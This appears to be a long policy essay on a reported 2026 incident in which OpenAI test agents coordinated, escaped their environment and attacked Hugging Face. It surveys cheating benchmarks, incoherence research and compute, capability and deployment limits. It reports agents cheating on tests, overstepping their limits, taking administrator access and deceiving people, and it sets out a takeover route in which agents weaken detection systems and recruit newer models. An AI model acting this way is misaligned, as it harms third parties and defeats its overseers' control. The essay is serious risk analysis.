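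Live monitoring would probably have worked too. OpenAI says the monitoring it now uses, in which a model reads the agents' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, because the agents were very open in their reasoning even while trying to disguise their actions. But OpenAI made this judgement after the event, when it knew what to look for. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and in June the staff on duty had let the test continue.

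Stopping the agents would have stopped the attack. Early on 12 July, many of them stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators identified as the attack's most important coordinators. The investigators don't know why. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply, and the company locked out the remaining agents the next day. The agents had made no arrangement to keep the leading ones running.

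In preliminary experiments, OpenAI also found that its normal safeguards, the instructions and software it uses in its products, could reduce models' tendency to break into systems during ExploitGym tasks more than a hundredfold. The experiments may not have included the research model, which OpenAI had locked away. But if a similar reduction had left 5 agents on the board instead of 500, the chance of success for the group in the example would have fallen from 1 in 4 to 1 in a million.

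The evidence is strongest that isolation or monitoring would have prevented this attack, fairly strong that a lone agent would have done much less, and weakest on what a slightly less capable model would have done. This favours the deployment view as an explanation of how OpenAI could have avoided the incident. But changing the deployment would not have removed the ability that made the attack possible. OpenAI could have made the same mistakes with a model from a few years earlier without any harm to Hugging Face.

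### Whether more capability would have meant catastrophe

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, is most worried about what a stronger model would do in the same situation. *We Must Pace the Frontier* argues that a group with similar misalignment and greater capability could have caused catastrophic damage. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months such a group might take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers that follow someone else's instructions. He thinks this could cost hundreds of billions of dollars. He wants companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up.

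One part of this argument is well supported. A more capable model wouldn't necessarily have had less reason to cheat, since no model can complete an impossible task. It would also have been better at escaping its own environment and breaking into other systems. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* adds that companies have already trained systems far more capable than the agents in the attack.

The step from there to a lasting botnet is more doubtful. The Hugging Face agents were trying to pass a test, and a more capable group might have succeeded sooner and stopped. A botnet that survived for months would also have to keep replacing the computers it lost, whereas these agents lost their access when Hugging Face cancelled their credentials. The damage Amodei describes would be at least 20 times NotPetya's. Criminals could give agents the aim of building a botnet, and OpenAI expects attackers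 to use groups of agents deliberately, but that is a different threat from the same misalignment in a stronger model.

The attack could have been worse even without greater capability. 80,000 Hours points out that the same group might have done far more harm to a target with weaker security and a more critical role, such as a hospital. That risk depends on which systems the group can access, so it would remain even if models stopped improving.

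Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, went further than Amodei. After the investigation, she said that in her personal view the attack was more than halfway from the cheating of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. The earlier cases mostly involved single agents that altered a test or opened a file of answers. In July more than a thousand agents worked together on projects that outlasted individual runs.

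Cotra describes how this could lead to a takeover. A group of agents would first set up a hidden operation on an AI company's own computers. It would weaken the systems meant to detect it and recruit newer models as the company built them. Meanwhile, the company would hand more of its work to its AI models, and governments and armed forces would come to depend on them. She expects leading models to be able to take the first step within about six months, though any takeover would come much later.

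Cotra had studied the agents' behaviour closely, and her comparison is a useful warning about how quickly it had changed. "Halfway" is harder to assess, because nobody has a scale for the distance to a takeover, and the hardest stages may come last. The July agents weren't trying to hide from people who were looking for them, they had no way of supporting themselves without OpenAI's computers, and the group's activity collapsed when many of its members stopped running. But OpenAI didn't connect its agents with the attack until a week after it was over, and a group that tried to stay hidden might have lasted much longer.

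Nearly every stage of her route to a takeover also depends on deployment. The company has to give the agents more of its work, and governments have to rely on the result. People might be more willing to do both if the agents were more capable, but they could still refuse.

### Bad security or bad aims

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, gives almost the opposite account in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*. She argues that basic engineering practice could have prevented the incident, and that talk of rogue machines helps OpenAI avoid responsibility and makes its products look powerful.

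The ignored warnings support much of this. OpenAI restarted the tests two days after learning that agents had taken control of a shared system. But basic security practice usually means fixing known flaws, and these agents found new ones. Even if OpenAI is fully to blame for the attack, its training could still have made the models more likely to carry it out.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, look for a middle ground between security specialists, who mostly see negligence, and AI safety researchers, who mostly see misaligned models. They agree that the incident was primarily a security failure, and say that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented it. But they don't think those methods will be enough as agents improve, so they want researchers to study control further, developers to build tools from that research,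 and organisations to use them. They expect extra money to achieve more in this work than in research on giving models better aims.

Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that their original essay paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, a gap that AI Futures Project had pointed out. They say they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they underestimated how quickly models could improve at cyberattacks.

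Their claim about prevention fits the evidence on isolation and monitoring well. They are less convincing when they cite the incident as support for their view that AI progress is continuous enough for people to notice dangerous behaviour early. They point out that the agents' behaviour became widely known while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. But the agents had put their effort into deceiving an automatic scorer and made little effort to deceive people. The traces they left are therefore poor evidence of how well they could have hidden from people if they had tried.

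Early signs did not lead to early action at OpenAI either. Hugging Face itself noticed the break-in, using its own AI tools to detect suspicious activity. Outsiders learned about the danger in time to respond, but only after the agents had attacked a company that had no part in the tests.

### Capability that belongs to the group

These readings give little attention to the possibility that the group itself was becoming more capable. In *AI doesn't need a mind to run amok* (Azhar, 2026), Anusar Farooqui argues that agents can build things that later agents use, so knowledge accumulates as it does in human cultures. He concludes that a group's capability could rise sharply even if its models don't improve. He also thinks that nobody can control such a group by working on the model alone.

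The attack provides some direct support. Over about four days, agents running on the same two models developed ways to send large files and set up personal mailboxes. They adopted rules for pausing or vetoing risky actions. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages with cryptographic keys. The agent that had started the board passed its notes to another agent with the same task and a bigger budget, so that the newcomer could continue the work.

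These arrangements often worked badly. One agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did. Another found that someone had overwritten its work despite a hold. Some of the coordination on the board probably took more effort than it saved, as it did for the less successful teams in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

Azhar disagrees with Farooqui on two points. He wouldn't call the agents a society, because they are essentially instances of one AI. He also doubts that the process is unbounded, because AI systems have so far mostly searched through possibilities and recombined existing ideas. The second doubt seems reasonable, given that the group never found a general way to fool the scorer. But a group can be dangerous without unlimited growth, and Azhar thinks recombination can achieve a lot. He also expects the cost of this sort of capability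 to fall to a tenth within a year or two, which would let many more people run such groups.

If Farooqui is right, testing one copy of a model will miss part of the danger. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, similarly argues that safety properties often don't carry over from individual agents to groups. A model might never attack anyone when it works alone, yet join an attack after reading a hundred messages from other agents that have joined. The July agents were already looking for ways to cheat before they found the board, and the group gave them better information, more ambitious plans and assignments to carry out.

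On 19 July, almost a week after the attack ended, agents running on a different internal OpenAI model found material the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the shared system. This is the clearest case of the accumulation Farooqui describes, because the new agents started with the results of the earlier agents' work.

A company could try to prevent this by wiping everything that agents share between runs. OpenAI had done so on 6 July, when it replaced the shared system and erased the messages on it, but the agents had a new board within three days. They were running on a research model that OpenAI had trained while earlier boards were in use. The training had reinforced the model's habit of looking for boards, and that habit remained after the wipe.

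## Whether more capable models behave worse

OpenAI's research model cheated more often as its training went on. Training usually makes a model more capable as well, so the Hugging Face attack raises the worry that capability and misbehaviour grow together. If they do, each new model will misbehave more often than the last and do more harm when it does. Even if the rate of misbehaviour stayed constant, a more capable model would be more dangerous in the same deployment. But if the rate falls fast enough as models improve, the most capable model might be the safest one to run, and capability alone would be a poor measure of danger.

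### How often agents cheat

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and averaged the share of runs in which each model cheated. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file another team was still using and didn't report it, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. These are some of the results:

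| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Opus 5, the opposite of what one would expect if cheating rose with ability. But strong models also differ a good deal. Gemini 4 Neon cheated ten times as often as Astra. The exact figures are uncertain because Gray Swan repeated each version of a scenario only five times. A rate below 1 percent may come from one or two runs, and the plausible range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 percent. A model might also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested.

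AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* examines cheating in tests of hacking ability. Every model AISI analysed sometimes tried to cheat, but the frequency did not consistently rise or fall with capability. AISI concludes that the details of a model's training have a large effect on cheating. It counted the attempts with an automated monitor, which may have missed some. If more capable models hide their cheating better, attempts could become more frequent with capability without the counts showing it.

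What looks like a model's propensity to cheat also depends partly on the operator's instructions. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest set listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. It cut the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, although four models cheated more when told not to.

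The same experiment shows why the link between cheating and capability is hard to measure. Under the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5 percent of the tasks, but only 26.1 percent without cheating. A model that cheats successfully looks more capable than it is, so tests that count those passes could make cheating and capability seem to rise together.

### A low rate in a large number of runs

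At Astra's rate of 0.8 percent, a million runs a day would produce about 8,000 cases of cheating, more than the roughly 6,300 that ten thousand runs of Gemini 3.8 Flash would produce. Real work may offer fewer chances to cheat than Gray Swan's scenarios, but even a much lower rate would produce many cases over enough runs.

The number of runs is also growing. If companies used all of the 4.6-fold yearly growth in capacity that Epoch AI estimated, they would have to cut the incident rate per run by the same factor every year to keep the number of incidents steady. The rate fell by a factor of about 3.4 from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5.

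None of this shows how serious the incidents are. The deleted file counts as one case of cheating, and by the same measure a break-in at another company would also count as one. Expected harm depends on severity as well as numbers:

expected harm = runs × rate × average harm per incident

If a new model cheats a tenth as often as the old one but does 20 times as much damage each time, the expected harm doubles. AISI describes a case that shows how the damage from each incident could grow. It had accidentally made one of its tasks impossible, and the model working on it ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own systems. The attempt set off an alert and did no damage, but AISI thinks it could have worked against less secure systems. A weaker model with the same inclination might not have found this route.

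An average can also hide rare disasters. If one case of cheating in a million were catastrophic, 8,000 cases a day would produce a catastrophe about every 125 days. Minor cheating may still be a useful warning sign. Faisal reports Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat during training later developed more serious misalignment.

### Accidents or wrong aims

The main threat under the capability view is a system that skilfully pursues the wrong aim for a long time. A system that fails differently on every run could cause accidents, but it would struggle to carry out a long plan against people.

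Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to find out which sort of failure becomes more common as models improve. They usually ran each model at least 30 times on the same question and divided its errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. They call the share of error that comes from variance "incoherence". As an invented example, suppose three agents each have to order 50 boxes, and someone runs each agent four times:

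| Agent | Boxes ordered | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60, 60, 60, 60 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| B | 40, 60, 40, 60 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| C | 49, 53, 49, 53 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 80% |

Agent A behaves as if it wanted 60 boxes, while agent B is right on average and wrong every time.

Hägele and colleagues applied versions of this measure to science and general-knowledge questions, software repair tasks and questions about AI safety. The models they tested included Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. The longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the more incoherent its errors became. When asked the same question about being disconnected repeatedly, Sonnet 4 gave a different answer almost every time.

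Models reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain why longer reasoning goes with more incoherence. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments aren't enough to establish the paper's conclusion. However, Hägele and colleagues also compared runs on the same question, and the longer runs were still more incoherent. This rules out difficulty as the explanation, but it doesn't show that longer reasoning causes incoherence, because incoherence may instead make a model reason for longer.

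The results on ability are less clear. As the Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more coherent on easy questions and, if anything, less coherent on the hardest ones. The blogger RobertM objects, in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, that coherence stayed the same or rose with model size in most of the experiments. One of the researchers replied to the post that incoherence rose with intelligence in two of three settings. One was a survey of how intelligent and coherent people think various animals, organisations and AI models are, and the other was a toy mathematical task. These two settings are weak evidence that more capable language models fail less purposefully.

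RobertM also points out that the random share of an agent's error doesn't measure how dangerous the agent is. Agent C is far better at its job than agent A, and its high incoherence only means its small remaining errors are mostly random. A very capable system could be highly "incoherent" in this sense and still carry out almost everything it attempted.

The measure also depends on what training rewards. Hägele and colleagues thought their tasks had well-chosen targets, and they worry that where training rewards the wrong thing, consistent errors will become the main kind of error as models improve. OpenAI's training had rewarded some cheating, and most of the established users of the agents' message board then joined the Hugging Face attack. Their behavior looks much more like agent A's than agent B's, although they had influenced one another.

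Running many copies can also reduce randomness. When the researchers averaged a model's answers over several runs, variance fell in proportion to the number of runs and bias didn't change. If 100 independent copies of agent C each proposed an order and the company used the average, incoherence would drop from 80 percent to about 4 percent. Averaging is harder with actions, which agents often can't undo. But where it works, a large group could pursue a wrong aim more steadily than any of its members.

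### Accuracy without dependability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, asked whether agents had become more dependable as they became more accurate. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general assistant tasks, such as finding information on the web, and 26 airline customer-service tasks. Each agent tried every task five times. They also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data, and made tools fail 20 percent of the time.

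One of their 12 measures is how consistently an agent succeeds or fails at a task:

consistency = (2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of an agent's tries at a task that succeed. Suppose one agent always succeeds at 80 percent of its tasks and always fails at the rest, while another succeeds four times out of five at every task. Both are 80 percent accurate, but the first scores 1 for consistency and the second scores 0.36. A company can avoid the first agent's failures by not giving it the tasks it fails at. That doesn't work for the second agent, which might fail at any task.

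Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, with moderate gains in customer service and almost none on the general tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models can attempt a task in more ways. The newest models' confidence matched their overall accuracy more closely, but on the general tasks it was no better at distinguishing their successes from their failures.

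This overall score leaves out safety, which Rabanser and colleagues measured separately by checking whether agents broke rules in customer service tasks. The most capable models from each company did best on this measure. But the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which is often an honest mistake, so greater ability could easily explain the improvement. The study also relied on another AI model to judge violations, and its two sets of tasks can't represent everything people use agents for.

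Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable without supervision. This supports the deployment view. A company that gives its agents more autonomy whenever their accuracy improves could have more accidents, even if its agents break fewer rules.

### Whether rogue agents lack intelligence

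If the most capable models break the fewest rules, agents that seem to go rogue may not be intelligent enough. Archer and Suhendra argued in October 2026 that apparently rogue behaviour shows a lack of general intelligence. Some cases fit this explanation, such as the Gemini agent that overwrote a user's files by mistake. AISI found that models often described their own cheating as allowed, perhaps because they had misunderstood the rules.

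Bostrom's orthogonality thesis explains why intelligence might not be enough to make a system behave well. A system can understand exactly what its users want and still pursue a different goal, just as a con artist can understand a victim very well and still cheat them.

Some agents' recorded reasoning shows that they knew about the rules they were breaking, so they didn't need more intelligence to discover them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were outside their task. AISI saw models consider whether an action would be cheating and then take it anyway. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes GPT-5.6 Sol raising concerns about forbidden actions before carrying them out, and Claude Mythos Preview recognising the rules but making exceptions for itself.

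Models often cheated without writing down any reasoning about it, so these records can't show what share of the cheating was deliberate. The orthogonality thesis doesn't predict that more capable models will behave worse, since it is equally compatible with Astra's 0.8 percent and Grok's 50.9 percent.

Someone could defend Archer and Suhendra's claim by defining general intelligence to include respect for rules. But under that definition, a system that plans better than people in every field might not count as generally intelligent, and it would be no less dangerous.

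### Low risk because of limited ability

Anthropic has to judge both what its models can do and what they tend to do when it estimates the danger from them. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that the company's safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from less pervasive misalignment. It concluded that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July.

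Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), checked this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and thought its report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked or cut the review but removed nothing.

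*Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogues cases in which agents overstepped their limits. In 25 of them, the agents also deceived people. The catalogue also gives some idea of what the models couldn't yet do. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, and keeping a rogue copy running against a determined effort to shut it down seemed well beyond them.

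It matters which factor keeps the risk low. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10 percent chance that a model would attempt something catastrophic, a 1 in 10,000 chance that it would be able to succeed, and a 50 percent chance that the safeguards would fail to stop it. If these chances are independent, the risk is 1 in 200,000. If a new model has a 1 in 100 chance of being able to succeed and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 1 in 2,000. To bring the risk back to 1 in 200,000, the company would need to improve alignment until an attempt was a hundred times less likely, or improve the safeguards until they were a hundred times less likely to fail.

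The review strongly supports the capability view. If today's models are safe because their abilities are limited, then companies are removing that protection by improving them, and a low rate of cheating in tests doesn't replace it. Anthropic says one limitation of its assessment is that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale.

The review also raises a concern that fits the deployment view. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of its report led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. How closely to monitor a model is a choice about how to run it, and the company can improve its monitoring without waiting for better ways to train good aims. It may not have much time to do so. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on far more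 of the company's private data, also judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

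## What each view would limit, and how those limits fail

METR's reviewers thought the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low mainly because their abilities were limited. Someone who holds the capability view would try to keep that protection by limiting what companies build. Someone who holds the deployment view would focus more on limiting how organisations run existing models. Each kind of limit has gaps, and lawmakers have started to combine the two.

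### Limits on training compute

The simplest way to limit what companies build is to limit the computing they use for training. A company can estimate the total before it starts, using a common rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters (weights) on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. A law can impose extra duties or a ban on every model trained with more than a chosen number of operations, and nobody has to agree beforehand on what the model can do.

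A training threshold works only as long as more training means more ability. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws in the United States, the European Union, Britain and China relied largely on that assumption, while companies were turning to longer reasoning at run time. His suggestion that pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, might be reaching its limits looks less likely now, since companies still invest heavily in it. But his point about run time still holds, because a model does better on some tasks when its owner pays for more tokens, and a training threshold doesn't count those tokens.

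A developer can also train a small model on a stronger model's outputs, which is called distillation. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek did this with Qwen2.5-32B, using about 800,000 examples prepared with its much larger model R1. The small model solved 72.6 percent of the problems in a mathematics competition. The same small model solved 47 percent when DeepSeek trained it by trial and error instead.

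Qwen2.5-32B has about 32 billion parameters and was trained on up to 18 trillion tokens, so its original training took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations. Even if each of DeepSeek's examples was 10,000 tokens long, one pass through all of them would have added less than 0.1% to that total. The small model gained much of the benefit of R1's training while staying well below a threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

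Better training methods also let capable models fall below the threshold, though more slowly. If the computation needed to train a model with a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take less than 10²⁵ in a little over two years. Officials could lower the threshold to keep up, but the rule would then cover more and more developers, including many whose models posed no danger.

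These gaps matter more for some threats than for others. The first system able to overpower humanity would probably come from one of the largest training runs, which a compute threshold would cover. But an attacker who wants help with a weapon can wait until a model that anyone can download is able to provide it, and that model may be small enough to fall below the threshold.

### Thresholds for dangerous abilities

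Several AI companies have promised to test directly for dangerous abilities. Their safety frameworks name such abilities, for example giving a novice real help towards a biological weapon, and set out the safeguards needed before releasing a model that has them. Stix and colleagues note that some companies also assess abilities that a system could use to undermine human control.

A small model that passes such a test gets the same treatment as a large one, which avoids the main problem with compute thresholds. But companies test only periodically. If time horizons on cyber tasks double every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, they grow to about 2.4 times their length in six months. To keep a model from passing the dangerous level between tests, a company that tested twice a year would have to act when the model reached about 40 percent of that level. A company that tested every three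 months could wait until about 64 percent. A test can also miss an ability because the testers gave the model poor tools or too few tokens, or because the model held back.

An AI company usually sets its own threshold, runs the test and interprets the result. Anthropic and OpenAI both reduced the role of self-replication in their policies while models were getting better at it. They may have had good reasons, but no outsider could stop them. In September 2026, ARI (2026) and other organisations wrote to US Senate leaders asking the government to set binding standards and require independent audits. They argued that when openness is voluntary, the companies decide how far it goes.

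A threshold also protects people only through what the company does when a model crosses it. The company typically strengthens security, filters the model's answers or restricts who can use it, and most of these measures limit deployment. If the capability view is right that such limits fail against a capable enough system, a threshold that triggers only more of them will fail too. To work, the threshold would have to stop the company from building or running the model at all.

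### Slowing development

Amodei wants safety research to have time to keep up. In his September essay, he says slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how a dangerous model might behave. Current models are much more useful to study, and he thinks an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced in November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to allow time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff from improving models to safety work.

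Anthropic's six-week delay of a training run will probably have little effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports the AI Futures Project's median estimate that it postpones them by only 2 to 3 days, about 6 percent of the six weeks. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, and the postponed run can use its results. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

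In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both judgements can be right, since a six-week pause may erase much of one company's lead and still hardly change when the industry reaches a given ability. The figure of 2 to 3 days also measures only time. If better security prevented someone from stealing the weights, the pause would have achieved far more than a delay of a few days.

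Amodei also proposes that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. The wait is a limit on deployment, because it restricts how a company uses a finished model, but its purpose is to slow the growth of capability by slowing the loop in which AI builds better AI.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the effect on the arrival of superintelligence, and Lifland estimated it for two earlier milestones:

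| Waiting period | Milestone | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | AI research fully automated | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14 days | Nearly all office work automated | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14 days | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60 to 90 days | AI research fully automated | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60 to 90 days | Nearly all office work automated | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
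| 60 days | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

The delays are short because research carries on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. All these figures come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so the two sets of estimates don't independently confirm each other. None of the delays comes close to a year, even though Lifland generously assumes that the longer rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

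The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks companies should stop instead of slowing down, and in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) he considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China refused, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing their lead. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

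Much of this disagreement is about how long the safety work will take, which nobody can reliably estimate. Lifland expects it to take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so slowing down in one country wouldn't be enough. If a year or two is enough, as Amodei hopes, domestic rules could provide much of that time.

Competition makes all of these limits harder to impose. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of AI development. It says each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Anthropic had earlier suggested treaties on nuclear missiles as a loose model, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Inspectors can count missiles, but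 a company can speed up its research without building anything an outsider would see.

The lack of verification also weakens voluntary slowdowns. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but the industry needed predictable ones that outsiders could check. He added that companies still seemed to lack serious preventative controls. A company that slowed its training but kept running its agents as before would not address the deployment view's main concern.

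### Banning superintelligence

A ban on superintelligence is the most direct remedy if the capability view is right. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representatives Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez are promoting a bill called the Ban Superintelligence Act. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, reports that the bill would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Companies would need the department's permission to work on "advanced" AI and would have to give it full access to their computers and buildings. The worst offenders could go to prison for 20 years.

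The head of the department would decide what counts as advanced and could change the definition as the technology changed, for example by lowering the threshold as small models caught up. But the definition would still depend on some measurement, and both training compute and tests of ability have the gaps already described. Long prison sentences may deter people from knowingly crossing the threshold, but they help less if nobody can predict which training run will cross it. The law also couldn't bind developers in other countries without an international agreement.

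If the deployment view is right, a ban would give up the benefits of better models and do nothing about careless use of existing ones. In November it was still unclear whether more moderate Democrats would support the bill.

### Permissions and approval

The deployment view would first limit what each system can reach. Stix and colleagues break this into steps that an organisation can take today. Suppose a shop wants an agent to repair its payment page. The shop would first ask whether this is a high-stakes setting and how a failure there could spread to other systems. It would then ask whether the agent needs each tool, and list everything the agent could do with that tool. An agent that has to read customer records to find a fault doesn't need permission to delete them.

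This approach also guards against ordinary malfunctions, an advantage that people on the capability side sometimes overlook. Stix and colleagues argue that a malfunction could cause a loss of control, as misalignment could. Even if researchers learned to give every model good aims, organisations would still need to limit the damage models could do by mistake.

But permissions tend to widen. Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to push AI into more important work with broader access. Operators can also misjudge what the permissions allow. OpenAI, for example, wrongly thought its test agents were isolated.

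Human approval of each important action catches some of what permissions miss, but it requires many reviewers. Suppose each agent takes one action a minute, one action in 20 needs approval, and a reviewer takes 30 seconds to judge it. One reviewer can keep up with 40 agents. Ten thousand agents need 250 reviewers on duty at all times, or more than a thousand employees working 40 hours a week. A firm that hires them may lose business to a competitor that doesn't.

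Reviewers also stop paying attention. At that pace a reviewer judges 960 requests in an eight-hour day. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, the reviewer will see one about every two working weeks and approve nearly everything else. Asking for approval only when an action is hard to reverse would make the job more bearable, but identifying those actions correctly in advance would matter more.

If the capability view is right, approval may also fail because reviewers can't judge a superhuman system's plans, and adding staff wouldn't fix that.

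### Caps on numbers and speed

In *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (September 2026), the management scholar Tom Davenport proposed outlawing large swarms of agents. He thinks the trouble starts when there are too many agents for people to oversee, and that people can oversee only a small group, perhaps fewer than ten. Besides the Hugging Face attack, he cites reports that OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems, a site where programmers share code, and got into several Australian government websites.

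Davenport gives no data for the figure of ten, and the right number must depend on what the agents do. A person could more easily follow 50 agents that each file one report a day than one agent that changes a live system every second. But his proposal is a sensible response to the problem with reviewers. If approval works only for small groups of agents, a law that requires approval must also limit the size of groups, or the approval will often be a formality.

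A law capping the number of agents would be difficult to write. The agents that attacked Hugging Face weren't supposed to be a group. In the hospital example, 200 organisations each ran one agent, so all of them would have complied with a cap of ten. A cap also doesn't limit how much work the agents do, because ten agents running at 100 times human speed do as much as a thousand at human speed. And it would have prevented OpenAI from using 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, although they were only doing mathematics.

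A company that sells access to a model can cap how many instances each customer runs. Criminals can evade the cap by opening many accounts or downloading a model. Davenport himself mentions an Anthropic report on hackers who already use swarms.

Limits on speed and spending are easier to justify, because they can apply to particular actions. The five-second trading pause in 2010 caused very little disruption and helped to end a crash. But an agent can defeat a badly designed limit without meaning any harm. If orders above 1,000 vials have to wait until morning, an agent that needs 1,500 may place two orders of 750 because that is the quickest way to finish its task. A cap on the day's total would stop this, but it would also delay some orders needed in genuine emergencies.

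### Monitoring, shutdown and recovery

Monitoring lets an organisation leave its agents alone until something looks wrong. Whether this is practical depends on the number of false alarms. Suppose a company has a million runs a day, ten of which involve serious misbehaviour. Its monitor catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags one harmless run in a thousand. Staff then receive about 1,009 alerts a day, of which only nine are real.

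The company can investigate all of these alerts if it has enough reviewers, but they may start to dismiss them. An automatic response to every alert would avoid that problem but interrupt about a thousand harmless runs a day. A more accurate monitor or fewer runs would reduce the number of false alarms, so limiting the number of runs also makes monitoring work better.

Most monitors of large groups of agents will have to be AI systems themselves. Davenport cites a paper in which Google DeepMind researchers expect agents to monitor one another but say that how to do this is an important unsolved problem. Monitors also need to run on systems that the agents can't change. OpenAI's agents gained administrator control of a system shared by thousands of tests and could have altered any monitor or speed limit that ran on it.

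Shutting a system down is the last resort if monitoring fails. It works best when the system runs only on the developer's computers and someone is willing to turn it off. The developer can't shut down stolen copies or copies of a model that anyone can download. Shutdown also becomes harder as people come to depend on the system. A hospital that can't order drugs without its agent will hesitate to switch the agent off over one suspicious message.

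Recovery plans are therefore important for shutting down an AI agent as well as for accidents. A hospital that practises ordering drugs by telephone can turn its agent off early because staff can still place orders. Backups helped Maersk rebuild after NotPetya, and they would help just as much after a mistake by an AI agent.

Limits on strong models can hinder recovery from an attack. When Hugging Face's security team tried to use Anthropic's models to analyse the July attack, safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained attack commands. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the team turned to GLM-5.2, a downloadable Chinese model, to reconstruct about 17,600 recorded events. Defenders could avoid this problem by arranging special access before an emergency. If a law had banned such downloadable models, the team would have had fewer options.

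### Limits that start too late

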